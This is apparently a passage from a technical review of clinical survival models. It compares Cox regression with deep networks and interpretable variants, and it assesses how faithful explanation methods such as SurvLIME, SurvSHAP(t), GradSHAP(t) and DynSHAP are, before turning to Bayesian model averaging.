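How researchers tune a network can matter more than whether they use one. They try several combinations of settings, such as the number of nodes and the length of training, and keep the one that scores best on held-out patients, usually by the C-index. Dening and colleagues found that choosing by the integrated Brier score instead improved the Brier score by 0.020 for DeepSurv and 0.032 for DeepHit, and barely changed the C-index. The switch made almost no difference to the penalized Cox model.

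Those improvements are many times larger than the gap of about 0.001 between the Cox model and the networks on the ten medical datasets. A network tuned only for ranking could easily give patients less accurate survival probabilities than a Cox model would.

Dening and colleagues also tested calibration. On datasets with at most 40% censoring, the D-calibration test rejected the penalized Cox model in 25% of cases, DeepSurv in 28% and DeepHit in 34%. The Cox model, the readable one of the three, did slightly better, but none was reliably calibrated. On datasets with at least 80% censoring, the test never rejected the Cox model or DeepSurv, and it rejected DeepHit in only 13% of cases. They warn that these low rejection rates mostly reflect a weakness of the test, which seldom detects bad calibration when few patients have had the event.

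### Genes, scans and long records

In these benchmarks, networks had the most trouble with genomic data, even though they seem well suited to finding interactions among thousands of genes that no analyst would think to specify. Genomic datasets typically have far more variables than patients. One in the benchmark by Dening and colleagues has 15,500 variables for 123 patients, and with so few patients a flexible model can find patterns that exist only by chance. As the number of variables grew, the Brier scores of several networks got worse, while the penalized Cox model and the random survival forest remained reliable.

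Better settings might improve DeepHit's accuracy. In an extra test on a dataset with 295 patients and 4,912 variables, Dening and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random nodes during training to discourage the network from memorizing patients. Switching off half the nodes raised DeepHit's C-index from 0.653 to 0.725, but both figures varied by about 0.08 between test runs, so the improvement is uncertain.

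Gammall and Lai (2025), in *Pan-cancer predictive survival model development and evaluation*, combined genetic and clinical data on 9,977 patients in England with ten types of cancer. A penalized Cox model ranked patients best in four cancers, and a tree-based model ranked them best in the other six. DeepSurv was not the best model for any cancer. Genetic data improved predictions in only four cancers, and only marginally in one of them.

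This was an imperfect test of what networks can do. The largest group had 2,605 patients, and most of the genetic variables recorded only whether a gene had a small mutation. Gammall and Lai also picked each winner by its score on the final test patients. They tried four versions of each Cox and tree-based model but only two of DeepSurv, so DeepSurv had fewer chances to win by luck.

The case for a network is stronger with scans. A Cox model cannot use a raw image until somebody turns it into variables, such as tumor volume, and a network may detect details that nobody thought to measure. But none of these benchmarks includes images, and comparisons on images can easily be unfair. If a network that uses scans beats a Cox model that uses only age and cancer stage, the improvement may come from the extra information in the scan rather than the network's flexibility. A fairer comparison would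 also give the Cox model a radiologist's measurements.

Long health records raise the same problem. A simple table leaves out the order and timing of a patient's diagnoses and test results, which a network could learn from. Dening and colleagues included records from 54,724 patients in intensive care, but they averaged the vital signs and laboratory results over the first 24 hours. Their benchmark therefore doesn't measure what a network would gain from the full sequence.

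A simple model can be hard to beat even on hospital records. *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* (2026) reports C-index scores on two sets of intensive care records, eICU and MIMIC-IV. On eICU, the Cox model scored 0.754, ahead of a random survival forest at 0.715 and a boosted tree model at 0.723. On MIMIC-IV, it scored 0.795, slightly behind the forest at 0.807 and the boosted model at 0.804. To justify its opacity, a network trained on whole records would have to clearly beat scores like these on the same patients, against a simpler model given a reasonable summary of the same records.

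Researchers train a newer kind of neural network, the tabular foundation model, on many tables in advance so that it can forecast from a new table with little or no further training. *SurvICL* (2026) presents one for survival data and compares it with four others, as well as with older networks, tree-based models and the Cox model. Neither of the two large neutral comparisons included a tabular foundation model. If such models can predict well from a few hundred patients, the advice to prefer a Cox model for small datasets may no longer hold. They would probably be even harder to follow than DeepSurv, because each forecast depends on the table of past patients as well as on the network's weights.

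### One curve for each variable

The choice is not only between a Cox model and a black box. A neural additive Cox model keeps the Cox formula but replaces each weight with a small network that sees only one variable:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

Here f(x) is the log-risk, as in DeepSurv, and each g is a curve that a doctor can see on a graph. Suppose the curve for age is 0.1 at age 50 and 0.8 at age 70. The difference is 0.7, so the older patient's hazard is exp(0.7), or about 2.0, times as high if everything else is the same. Unlike the straight line in a Cox model, the curve can rise steeply at some ages and level off at others.

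An additive model cannot represent an interaction, such as age mattering more once a tumor has spread. *CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this can reduce accuracy, using simulated patients. When two variables interacted strongly, DeepSurv reached a C-index of 0.779 and the additive model only 0.708. An ordinary Cox model scored 0.500, no better than chance, because the true effects were U-shaped and the model fits only straight lines.

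The additive model gave up much less accuracy on real data. On records of 458,117 patients from SEER, a US cancer registry, the Cox model scored 0.801, the additive model 0.839 and DeepSurv 0.844. The additive model achieved almost nine-tenths of DeepSurv's improvement over the Cox model. In this dataset, most of what the Cox model's straight lines missed was the shape of individual effects, which a reader can see in the additive model.

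Part of the Cox model's deficit may come from Alabdallah and colleagues' use of number codes for some categories. A Cox model treats these codes as a scale, as if category 4 had twice the effect of category 2, while a curve can go up and down between them. Giving each category its own weight might have narrowed the gap. Most hospitals have far fewer patients than SEER. On a smaller dataset of 7,874 people, the Cox model scored 0.783, DeepSurv 0.785 and the additive model 0.786.

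A readable model can still be misread. In a simulation with three variables of known importance, the additive model matched the other models' C-index but appeared to rank the variables in the wrong order. Alabdallah and colleagues take this as evidence that additive models can give invalid explanations. Their measure of importance may partly explain the result. They averaged the size of each curve's output, but adding a constant to a curve can increase that average without changing how the model compares patients. SHAP, which measures contributions relative to an average, ranked the same model's variables differently, which is consistent with this explanation. Centering every curve on zero before comparing them would probably avoid the problem.

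### Weights that change with the patient

Alabdallah and colleagues propose a different compromise in CoxSE. It looks like a Cox model, but a network chooses the weights for each patient:

f(x) = w₁(x)x₁ + w₂(x)x₂ + …

Each weight depends on all of the patient's variables, so the model can represent interactions. The model and DeepSurv both scored 0.779 on the simulated patients whose variables interacted and 0.844 on the SEER records. Alabdallah and colleagues do not report Brier scores for any of their models.

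A doctor using CoxSE would see a list of weights for each patient. The network could reach the same log-risk with many different sets of weights. For the older patient with spread from the earlier example, whose log-risk was 1.10, it could give age 0.1 and spread 1.0, or the reverse. CoxSE therefore adds a penalty during training that pulls each weight toward the slope of the log-risk, which is how fast the log-risk changes when that variable changes a little. The penalty also helps give similar patients similar weights. In tests, CoxSE's explanations changed less between similar patients than SHAP explanations of DeepSurv did.

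However, the weights cannot fully match the model's slopes while also adding up to the log-risk. In the example, age added 0.2 alone and 0.6 with spread, and spread added 0.5 alone and 0.9 in an older patient. A smooth model with these effects has slopes of 0.6 and 0.9 for the patient with both risk factors. These slopes add up to 1.5, but the weights must add up to the log-risk of 1.10. A stronger penalty reduces the mismatch by making the model more like an ordinary Cox model, but this also makes it less flexible.

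CoxSE is also only partly readable. A doctor can see that age has a weight of 0.4 for one patient but not why the weight differs for the next, because an ordinary neural network computes the weights.

### An equation from a network

SurvKAN aims for something closer to a formula on paper. It uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a separate curve for each connection and simply adds up the results at each node. Time enters as one more variable:

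log h(t | x) = KAN(x, t)

After training, a procedure removes the weak connections and replaces the remaining curves with standard functions. For METABRIC, a set of breast cancer records, Mastroleo and colleagues obtained this equation:

log h = 1.73 × time + 0.26 × chemotherapy + 1.29 × sin(0.61 × age − 0.78) + 0.28

In this equation, time runs from 0 to 1, and age must be on a transformed scale too. A doctor can see that the hazard grows over time and that it rises with age before leveling off. Chemotherapy appears to multiply the hazard by exp(0.26), or 1.30. Mastroleo and colleagues explain that doctors give chemotherapy to patients with more severe disease, so the term does not mean that the treatment is harmful, though a patient reading the equation could easily conclude that it is.

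Mastroleo and colleagues' equation for GBSG2, another breast cancer dataset, shows why it helps to see inside a model. It adds 0.38 to the log-hazard for a grade II tumor but only 0.30 for grade III, which is normally more dangerous. They do not comment on this, but a cancer doctor would probably notice it and ask for a check.

The equations also lack the feature meant to set SurvKAN apart, a ratio between two patients' hazards that can change over time. Mastroleo and colleagues included time as an input for this purpose. In both equations, however, time is a separate term that is the same for everyone, so the ratio stays constant, as in a Cox model. Both equations are additive, with only a few terms and no interactions between variables.

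Across the ten datasets, SurvKAN had an average C-index of 0.711 and an average integrated Brier score of 0.145, slightly better than DeepSurv's 0.705 and 0.148. The intervals for individual datasets are far wider than these differences, so the two models probably performed about equally well. Mastroleo and colleagues give no separate scores for the shortened equations, which are the part a doctor would read, so the averages don't show whether shortening them reduces accuracy.

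### Two numbers in place of a curve

Versnjak, Welte and colleagues (2026), in *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction*, make the output of a network easier to interpret. Their model predicts the log-odds of having had the event by time t, which is the logarithm of the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event. In the version that did best on their larger dataset, the formula is:

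L(x, t) = z₁(x) + z₂(x) × log(t / t₀)

The first number, z₁, gives the patient's log-odds of death at a chosen time t₀, and z₂ gives how fast they increase after that. If t₀ is five years and a patient has a 51% chance of living that long, the odds of death are 0.49 to 0.51, so z₁ is about −0.04. If z₂ is 1.2, the log-odds at ten years are −0.04 + 1.2 × 0.69 = 0.79, which means a 31% chance of survival. A doctor could use the two numbers to separate early danger from danger that builds up later.

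An ordinary network with two to four hidden layers computes the two numbers from the patient's variables, and the formula does not show how. Versnjak and colleagues use a computed explanation to divide the result among the variables. These explanations are quick to compute for any time, but the model is not readable by the definition used here.

Versnjak and colleagues built the model so that both numbers tend toward zero when it has little information about a patient, which seems questionable for prognosis. When both are zero, the log-odds are zero and the predicted risk is 50% at every time. They describe this as a cautious default, but for a disease that few patients die of, the survival curve of the whole group would be a much better guess.

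The new model ranked patients well on SUPPORT2, a dataset of 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients, with a C-index of 0.83, against 0.81 for both DeepSurv and an additive Cox network and 0.80 for the Cox model. On a second dataset of only 160 patients with a narrowed aorta, the Cox model had the highest score, 0.68, and the three versions of the new model scored between 0.60 and 0.66, but the intervals around those scores all overlap. The C-index measures only how well a model ranks patients, so Versnjak and colleagues' accuracy comparison doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities are right.

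| Model | What a doctor can read | Test data | Cox model | This model | DeepSurv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive Cox model | A curve for each variable | SEER | 0.801 | 0.839 | 0.844 |
| CoxSE | Weights for one patient | SEER | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| SurvKAN | A short equation, after pruning | Average of ten datasets | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.705 |
| Odds-structured regression | Early and later risk, but not their causes | SUPPORT2 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

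(The last three columns give the C-index.)

All of these tests come from researchers who had designed at least one of the models, and neutral comparisons may be less favorable. Dening and colleagues tested CoxKAN, a relative of SurvKAN that keeps the Cox formula, and found it stable and competitive, especially for ranking patients. On genomic data, however, it often failed to finish within the time limit.

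### When there is too much to read

These results largely support Rudin's claim for tables of clinical variables. A Cox model loses little or no accuracy with a few thousand patients or fewer. It can be clearly less accurate than a black box on a very large registry, but on the SEER records an additive model came within half a percentage point of the black box.

A common reply to Rudin is that readable models stop being readable as they grow. The best-performing lung cancer model in Gammall and Lai's study was a penalized Cox model with 79 variables. Anyone can check its weights one at a time, but few doctors could keep them all in mind while talking to a patient.

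Overlapping variables make the weights harder to interpret. The models in that study used emergency admissions, planned admissions and total admissions, among other measures of hospital use. In a Cox model that contained both emergency and total admissions, the weight for emergencies would describe the difference between patients with the same total but different numbers of emergencies. This comparison is reasonable, but most people reading the weight would have a different one in mind.

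Rudin proposes much shorter models, such as point scores with a handful of variables. Neither large benchmark measured how much accuracy a survival model loses when an analyst cuts it down that far. A short list of variables would at least make odd predictors easier to spot. In nine of the ten cancers that Gammall and Lai studied, the most important variable was the route by which the patient had reached the hospital, and an unknown route predicted shorter survival. They suspect that the missing entries mostly belonged to patients diagnosed in an emergency or after an urgent referral. If so, the model depends on missing entries in one set of records and could fail at a hospital that records every patient's route.

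A model can use a short list of variables from an image only if somebody measures them first. Rudin points to networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. A doctor can see which example the network matched to a patient's scan, but still has to trust the network's measure of how similar the two are.

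## Whether computed explanations describe the network correctly, in theory and simulation

When a deep survival model is not readable by design, researchers have to compute explanations for its forecasts. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does with its inputs. This is hard to check because the network is too complex for researchers to work out the correct explanation by reading it. They therefore test explanation methods on models simple enough to read, or on simulated patients whose true risks they set themselves.

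Simulated patients are an imperfect test of whether an explanation describes the network correctly. If the network has learned the simulated risks badly, a correct explanation of it will differ from the truth about the patients.

### A Cox model fitted around one patient

Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, build a Cox model that imitates the black box near a single patient. The procedure makes many copies of the patient's record (about 1,000 in their tests) and changes the variables slightly at random in each copy. It runs every copy through the black box and records the cumulative hazard at each time. Then it looks for the Cox weights that come closest to reproducing all these curves:

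ln H(t | copy) ≈ ln H₀(t) + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here H₀(t) is a baseline estimated from the training data, and the copies most similar to the patient count most. The weights b are the explanation. If the network behaves like a Cox model near this patient, and its cumulative hazard rises by 4% with each extra year of age, the weight for age will be about 0.04.

Kovalev and colleagues simulated two groups of patients in which different variables mattered. They trained a single Cox model on both groups and treated it as a black box. One set of weights could not fit both groups, so the model's weights differed from the true ones. A faithful explanation should match the model even where the model is wrong, and SurvLIME's weights were closer to the model's (typical errors of 0.023 and 0.014 in the two groups) than to the true ones (0.089 and 0.065).

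The test was easy, though, because the black box was itself a Cox model. When Kovalev and colleagues explained random survival forests, they could compare only the survival curves, since a forest has no weights to check against. The curves matched well, but quite different weights can produce similar curves. With forests trained on 10 to 40 patients, the explanations' weights changed completely from one training set to the next. They attributed this to the forests, whose predictions also changed a lot, in which case the explanations could still be accurate.

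More fundamentally, *SurvBeX* (2023) points out that hazards may not be proportional even among nearly identical patients, in which case no set of Cox weights can match the black box. SurvLIME also gives each variable one number for the whole follow-up, so it can't show an effect that changes over time.

### Dividing the survival curve among the variables

*SurvSHAP(t)* (Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues, 2022) explains the survival curve directly, without an intermediate Cox model. It uses Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the patient's variables, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's predicted survival and the average prediction.

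Take an invented model with two variables, age and cancer stage. The average predicted five-year survival is 0.70, and this patient's is 0.30. To find the forecast with only age known, the method keeps the patient's age, fills in the stage from other patients and averages the results, which gives 0.60. With only the stage known, the forecast is 0.50. The credit for each variable depends on which one the method reveals first, so it averages over both orders:

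| Order | Age | Stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age first | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Stage first | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.40 |

SurvSHAP(t) repeats this calculation at every time, so each variable gets a curve showing how much it raises or lowers the patient's predicted survival at one year, two years and so on. Twenty variables can be known or unknown in more than a million combinations, so the software uses a sample of them.

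The contributions always add up to the gap, a property called local accuracy. Papers often measure it, and doing so catches some failures. Krzyziński and colleagues found that SurvLIME's Cox curves differed clearly from a forest's predictions. But local accuracy is a weak test of whether the credit went to the right variables, because an explanation that assigned the whole −0.40 to age would also add up.

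A better test used 1,000 simulated patients with five variables. The first variable lowered the hazard early on and raised it later, three others had constant effects, and the fifth was essentially noise. Krzyziński and colleagues trained a random survival forest and a Cox model, then counted the patients for whom a variable's contribution changed sign during follow-up. The method correctly described a difference between the two models. The first variable's contribution changed sign in 95% of patients with the forest and in none with the Cox model, which cannot represent a reversal.

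However, with the forest, the noise variable's contribution also changed sign in 48% of patients, and the contributions of the three variables with constant effects did so in 13% to 27%. Krzyziński and colleagues think that the forest had spread some of the changing effect over the other variables. Contributions close to zero can also change sign for trivial reasons, so a doctor should ignore a change of sign unless the contributions are fairly large.

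Krzyziński and colleagues also compared the two methods on Cox models, where they could calculate the true order of variable importance for each patient. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with that order, SurvSHAP(t) scored 0.917 and 0.745 on two simulated datasets, and SurvLIME scored 0.763 and 0.454. Krzyziński and colleagues invented SurvSHAP(t), and none of the models was a neural network.

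### A faster method for networks

*Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) tests explanations on deep survival models and proposes a faster method, GradSHAP(t). The method uses gradients, the rates at which a network's output changes with each input, which standard software can compute efficiently.

GradSHAP(t) explains a patient's prediction by picking a comparison patient at random from the data and moving in a straight line from the comparison patient's values to the patient's own. At several points along the line, it measures the slope of the survival prediction with respect to each variable. If the patient is 10 years older than the comparison patient, and predicted five-year survival falls by an average of 0.012 per year of age along the line, age gets an attribution of −0.12. The method averages the attributions over many comparison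 patients and repeats the calculation for each prediction time.

Langbein and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients, with one variable whose effect reversed partway through follow-up. They trained DeepSurv, DeepHit and CoxTime, a Cox-like network that takes time as an extra input. Gradient explanations showed the reversal in DeepHit and CoxTime but not in DeepSurv, which keeps the ratio between two patients' hazards constant over time. The DeepSurv explanations described the network correctly, but a doctor who relied on them to understand the patients would have missed the reversal.

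With CoxTime, as with the forest, some of the changing effect also showed up under other variables. Langbein and colleagues attribute this to the network, which had to learn the effect without being given its form. That is plausible, but nobody can read the network to rule out an error from the explanation method.

They found GradSHAP(t) much faster than SurvSHAP(t), especially with many variables. Measuring the slope at more points along each line took longer but made the contributions add up more exactly, which is again only local accuracy. More reassuringly, in a simulation with five variables of known strength, the two methods gave nearly identical rankings that agreed with the truth, while SurvLIME's ranking did not.

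A possible weakness of the straight line is that it can pass through inputs no real patient could have. Halfway between a patient whose tumor has spread and one whose tumor has not, the input for spread is 0.5. No such value appeared in training, so the network's slope there may have little to do with its predictions for real patients.

The method also works on images. Langbein and colleagues applied it to a DeepHit model that combined tissue images of brain tumors with age, sex and two genetic markers. For a 43-year-old man, the method attributed higher predicted survival at all times to one of the markers, a mutation known to improve the outlook, and lower predicted survival to the images. The first attribution fits medical knowledge, but neither could be checked against a known answer.

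Heat maps for other medical images give reason for caution. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, tools that used heat maps to mark the important parts of chest X-rays were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. The models in that study interpreted images and did not predict survival. A heat map may also mark the wrong place either because it misrepresents the network or because the network relied on the wrong part of the image.

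### Survival probabilities are not additive

Even an exactly calculated Shapley explanation can mislead a reader who takes a value of −0.15 for age to be the effect of age alone. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* that this problem is inherent in survival predictions.

In a Cox model, the variables' effects add on the log-hazard scale, multiply on the hazard scale, and combine in yet another way on the survival scale. In the Cox example from the start of this reference, greater age alone lowered five-year survival by 0.084 and spread alone lowered it by 0.160, for a sum of 0.244, but the two together lowered it by 0.288. The extra 0.044 belongs to neither variable alone and is an interaction on the survival scale, even though the model has no interaction term.

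Langbein and colleagues prove that this happens with Cox models in general when the variables are independent. Their method, SurvSHAP-IQ, reports interactions separately. For the patient with a predicted survival of 0.30, it would give −0.10 for age, −0.20 for stage and −0.10 for their interaction. Ordinary Shapley values split that last −0.10 equally between the two variables, which is why age received −0.15.

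Langbein and colleagues compared the output of SurvSHAP-IQ with the formulas they had used to generate the risks in ten simulated scenarios with three variables. On the log-hazard scale, the two matched when only a single variable's effect changed over time. When the interaction between two variables changed over time, one variable's own effect also appeared to change, although it was constant in the formula. On the hazard and survival scales, the output included interactions that were not in the formulas.

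These extra interactions are real features of the survival curve, but a reader could mistake them for something the model had learned about the disease. It is better to explain the log-hazard when the question is whether a network treats age differently once a tumor has spread. The survival scale is the right one for finding out how much survival the patient loses, and that explanation should include the interactions. The proofs cover only models in which the variables multiply a baseline hazard, which excludes DeepHit. When Langbein and colleagues applied SurvSHAP-IQ to a DeepHit model for breast cancer, they also found different interactions depending on which of the model's outputs they explained.

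A doctor can learn things from the interactions between variables that their separate contributions don't show. In a tree-based model for patients with melanoma of the eye, a small tumor and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. Langbein and colleagues take this as a sign that the two variables carry overlapping information.

However, the repair makes explanations longer. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and 70 variables, the most that Langbein and colleagues tried, form 2,415. They did not include interactions among three or more variables, or settle how to present the results so that people can understand them.

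### Patients measured many times

The methods described so far assume one value per variable, but hospital records often contain a long series of blood tests. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) divides a patient's history into time bins and treats each variable in each bin as a separate player, so ten kinds of blood test in 12 monthly bins become 120 players.

The basic version, Kernel DynSHAP, calculates the forecast without a particular value by substituting one from another patient. This can create an impossible history. A patient's bilirubin, a measure of liver function, might be normal in March, ten times too high in April and normal again in May. No such patient appeared in the training data, so the network's forecast may be meaningless. Temporal DynSHAP instead uses a linear formula to predict the substitute value from the previous time bin.

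Anokhina and colleagues tested both versions on two networks, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit (a version of DeepHit that reads a series of visits), using 2,000 simulated patients. The table shows the typical error in the contributions (root mean squared error, lower is better).

| Method | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal DynSHAP | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Kernel DynSHAP | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
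| Random numbers, as a control | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

Temporal DynSHAP had half the basic version's error on DySurv but twice its error on Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did slightly worse than random numbers. It did beat random numbers on a second measure, which gives less weight to large errors. The test should have favored Temporal DynSHAP, because Anokhina and colleagues calculated the true contributions by filling gaps in a similar way, with values that fit the rest of the patient's history. They suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may have failed to learn how the variables were linked over time. A method that describes one network well can fail badly on another, and a hospital could not check for this in the same way, because the true contributions are known only in simulation.

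In *DynSurvX*, Nguyen and Guilloux (2026) mainly try to reduce the computation needed for these calculations, which doctors would have to repeat after every new test result. Their method first treats each variable's whole history as one player and drops the unimportant variables. It then cuts the remaining histories in half, and keeps halving the parts that matter most. This took 41% to 80% less computation than WindowSHAP, an earlier method that divides histories into time windows. However, Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that the first step could discard a variable that mattered a great deal for a short time.

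On simulated patients, Nguyen and Guilloux compared DynSurvX's results for three networks with the variable importance they had calculated from the simulation. The agreement was closest for CoxSig, the network that predicted best. A faithful method would produce this pattern, since a network that has learned the true risks should also use the right variables, but the pattern doesn't prove that DynSurvX is faithful. Nguyen and Guilloux say that when a network predicts poorly, they cannot tell whether a discrepancy comes from the network, DynSurvX or both.

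They also explained the same three networks on records of breast cancer patients, where all three predicted about equally well. According to the explanations, one relied mostly on recent values of two tumor markers, another on early and recent values, and the third more evenly on values across time and on other variables. If all these explanations are faithful, the reasons given to a patient depend on which of several similarly accurate networks the hospital uses.

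### When methods and tests disagree

Different methods can also produce different explanations of the same model's predictions. Krzyziński and colleagues trained a Cox model on 299 patients with heart failure. SurvLIME most often ranked blood sodium as the most important variable, while SurvSHAP(t) most often ranked age first. Anokhina and colleagues applied Kernel DynSHAP and Temporal DynSHAP to a Dynamic-DeepHit model of liver disease. Kernel DynSHAP attributed nearly all of the prediction to the patients' latest measurements, while Temporal DynSHAP attributed more of it to earlier ones.

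For real patients, researchers usually try to settle such disagreements with a deletion test. They replace the values that the explanation ranks highest with values from other patients and record how much the forecast changes. If the explanation is faithful, the change should be large. In the liver disease data, replacing values in the order given by either version of DynSHAP changed the forecasts clearly more than replacing them in a random order. In a multiple sclerosis dataset with 98 mostly yes-or-no variables, a random order changed the forecasts about as much as either version's order when the network was DySurv.

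The deletion test does not always match the known truth. On the simulated patients, Temporal DynSHAP had half the error of Kernel DynSHAP for DySurv, but both methods scored 0.0213 on the deletion test. Anokhina and colleagues note that the test favors Kernel DynSHAP because the two fill gaps in the same way, with values from other patients. Temporal DynSHAP was meant to correct this flaw.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with consumer credit, finds that existing tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation. It attributes this to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, such as which claim about the model an explanation represents and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. Calling a paper's explanations "faithful" therefore means little unless the test is named.

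Researchers also point to agreement with medical knowledge. Anokhina et al. and Nguyen and Guilloux both report that their methods picked out bilirubin and albumin in liver disease, two markers doctors already use for prognosis. But a method that always named well-known risk factors would pass the same check even if it didn't use the network at all.

### The choice of comparison patient

A Shapley explanation divides the difference between a forecast and a reference, usually the average, among the patient's characteristics. A different reference gives a different explanation for the same network and patient, and both explanations are correct. In the invented example, the reference was 0.70, and age contributed −0.15. If the doctor instead compares the patient with someone of the same age at an earlier stage, whose forecast is 0.60, age contributes nothing and stage contributes −0.30.

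Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, argue that the average is a poor reference for survival times because a few very long ones can raise it. If five patients have predicted survival times of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 years, the mean is 6 years and the median is 3. For the patient with a forecast of 4 years, the contributions add up to −2 years against the mean and +1 year against the median, so the choice of reference determines whether the forecast looks bad or good. The median is also an actual patient's forecast, whereas none of the five has a forecast of 6 years.

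Median-SHAP uses the median where ordinary SHAP uses the mean. It was tested with random survival forests on 500 heart attack patients and 198 breast cancer patients. For comparison, a second model was trained to predict only whether a patient's forecast was above or below the median, and that model was explained with ordinary SHAP. On each dataset, median-SHAP came closer to these explanations than the usual version did for three of the four variables. This is only weak support, since a comparison built around the median favors a method that uses the median. The result shows only that the mean-based version explains something different, not that its explanations are wrong.

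An explanation should therefore state what the patient is being compared with. "Your stage lowers your chance of surviving five years by 25 percentage points" is incomplete without "compared with the average patient in our records". Those records may come from a hospital with much sicker patients.

### A reason for the forecast is not a cause of the disease

Patients who ask why their outlook is poor often want to know what they could change. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) use a simulation to show that a faithful explanation of a model cannot tell them this. Their XGBoost model, trained on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, diagnoses kidney disease rather than predicting survival. It was well calibrated and fairly accurate.

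In the simulation, smoking caused high blood pressure, which caused kidney disease. Older age also caused kidney disease, and insulin had no effect on it. The SHAP explanations seemed to contradict all of this:

- Smoking was the least important variable, because the model already knew each patient's blood pressure.
- Older patients appeared to be at lower risk. The data covered only people in the hospital, where older people are often admitted for other reasons.
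- Insulin was the most important variable, because it revealed which patients had diabetes, a cause of kidney disease that the model had no record of.

SHAP described the model correctly, since the model did use the variables in this way. But a doctor who stopped a patient's insulin because of the explanation would harm the patient without preventing kidney disease. Carriero and colleagues stress that the same applies to readable models. The chemotherapy term in SurvKAN's equation is an example from survival prediction. The paper that introduced GradSHAP(t) also warns against drawing causal conclusions from the method's explanations.

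The simulation also complicates the use of explanations for spotting errors. The model linked older age to lower risk, which was correct for hospital patients and helped it predict, but a doctor who saw this link would probably suspect a fault. The link would become a fault only if somebody used the model on people outside the hospital.

### Judging one forecast or checking a whole model

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They describe several ways explanations can fail and recommend rigorously testing models instead, both on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere. They caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

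A doctor needs to know whether a forecast is good for an individual patient, but Shapley values can't show this because they add up to the forecast whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the network forecasts 0.30 for a patient, and the explanation attributes a reduction of 0.15 to age and 0.25 to stage. If the network had wrongly forecast 0.10, the explanation would have contained larger reductions and might have looked just as sensible.

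Krzyziński and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe a patient with heart failure for whom a forest and a Cox model used the platelet count differently, and suggest that a close look at the explanations would help a doctor decide which prediction is more adequate. This would work if the doctor knew how platelets should affect such a patient's prognosis. Otherwise, the doctor would learn how the models differ but not which one to believe, and a stronger reason to choose the forest would be its better accuracy across all the patients.

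The usual reply to the objection is that explanations help developers find faults. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi too argued for using explanations to audit models and catch their flaws and biases, in a September 2020 talk given before the paper came out. Langbein and colleagues also list debugging among the proper uses of GradSHAP(t).

Developers can make better use of an imperfect explanation than doctors can. They can look at thousands of explanations at once, so random errors in single cases matter less. They can also test a suspicion by removing a variable, retraining the network and measuring what changes. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes can do neither. But errors that a method makes for every patient would not average out, so developers too have reason to try more than one method.

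Such audits are still needed after testing on data from other hospitals, because that testing can miss a fault the hospitals share. The cancer models described earlier predicted shorter survival when a patient's route to the hospital was unknown. If every test hospital left the route blank for its emergency patients, a network that did the same would score well at all of them. Explanations for a few thousand patients could show how heavily the network relied on the blanks, and its developers could then ask what would happen at a hospital that filled them in.

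## Bayesian model averaging and Bayesian network survival models, tested on patient cohorts

Most Bayesian methods proposed for prognosis replace the neural network with a different model, whereas computed explanations leave it in place. Bayesian model averaging combines the forecasts of many Cox models and gives more weight to those that the data support. A Bayesian network survival model represents the variables as a graph and updates a patient's chance of the event as new information about the patient becomes available. Both ideas are older than DeepSurv, and researchers have tried both on patient records.

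### One Cox model out of thousands

With 15 candidate variables, a researcher can build 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different Cox models by including or leaving out each variable. Researchers usually choose a model by stepwise selection. In the backward version, they fit a model with every variable, then repeatedly drop the one with the weakest evidence of an effect and refit the model until every remaining variable passes a significance test. The published model might contain six variables, with error ranges calculated as if the researchers had known from the start that these were the right six.

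This hides uncertainty in two ways. Another set of variables may have fitted the data almost as well and given some patients quite different forecasts, but readers never see it. The tests also favor variables that happened to look strong in this sample. If 20 useless variables each have a 5% chance of passing, one will pass on average and appear in the paper with a convincing p-value.

Raftery, Madigan and Volinsky (1996) made this objection to stepwise selection in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Survival Analysis Improves Predictive Performance* and extended an existing remedy, Bayesian model averaging, to the Cox model.

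### Weighting the models

The averaged forecast for a patient is:

S(t) = w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t) + …

Each S is one model's predicted survival, and each w is that model's posterior probability, meaning the probability that it is the correct model given the data. Bayes' theorem gives the weight of model k:

wₖ = P(data | model k) × P(model k) / (the sum of the same product over all the models)

P(model k) is the prior probability, which the researcher sets before seeing the data. P(data | model k) is hard to calculate because it averages over every value the model's own weights could take. Raftery, Painter and Volinsky (2005), in *BMA*, describe software that approximates it with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

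BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + d × log(n)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits. In a Cox model, it comes from comparing each patient who died with everyone still at risk. Here d is the number of variables and n is the sample size. Extra variables always improve the fit a little, so the second term penalizes them. P(data | model k) is roughly proportional to exp(−BIC/2), and if every model has the same prior probability, the priors cancel out.

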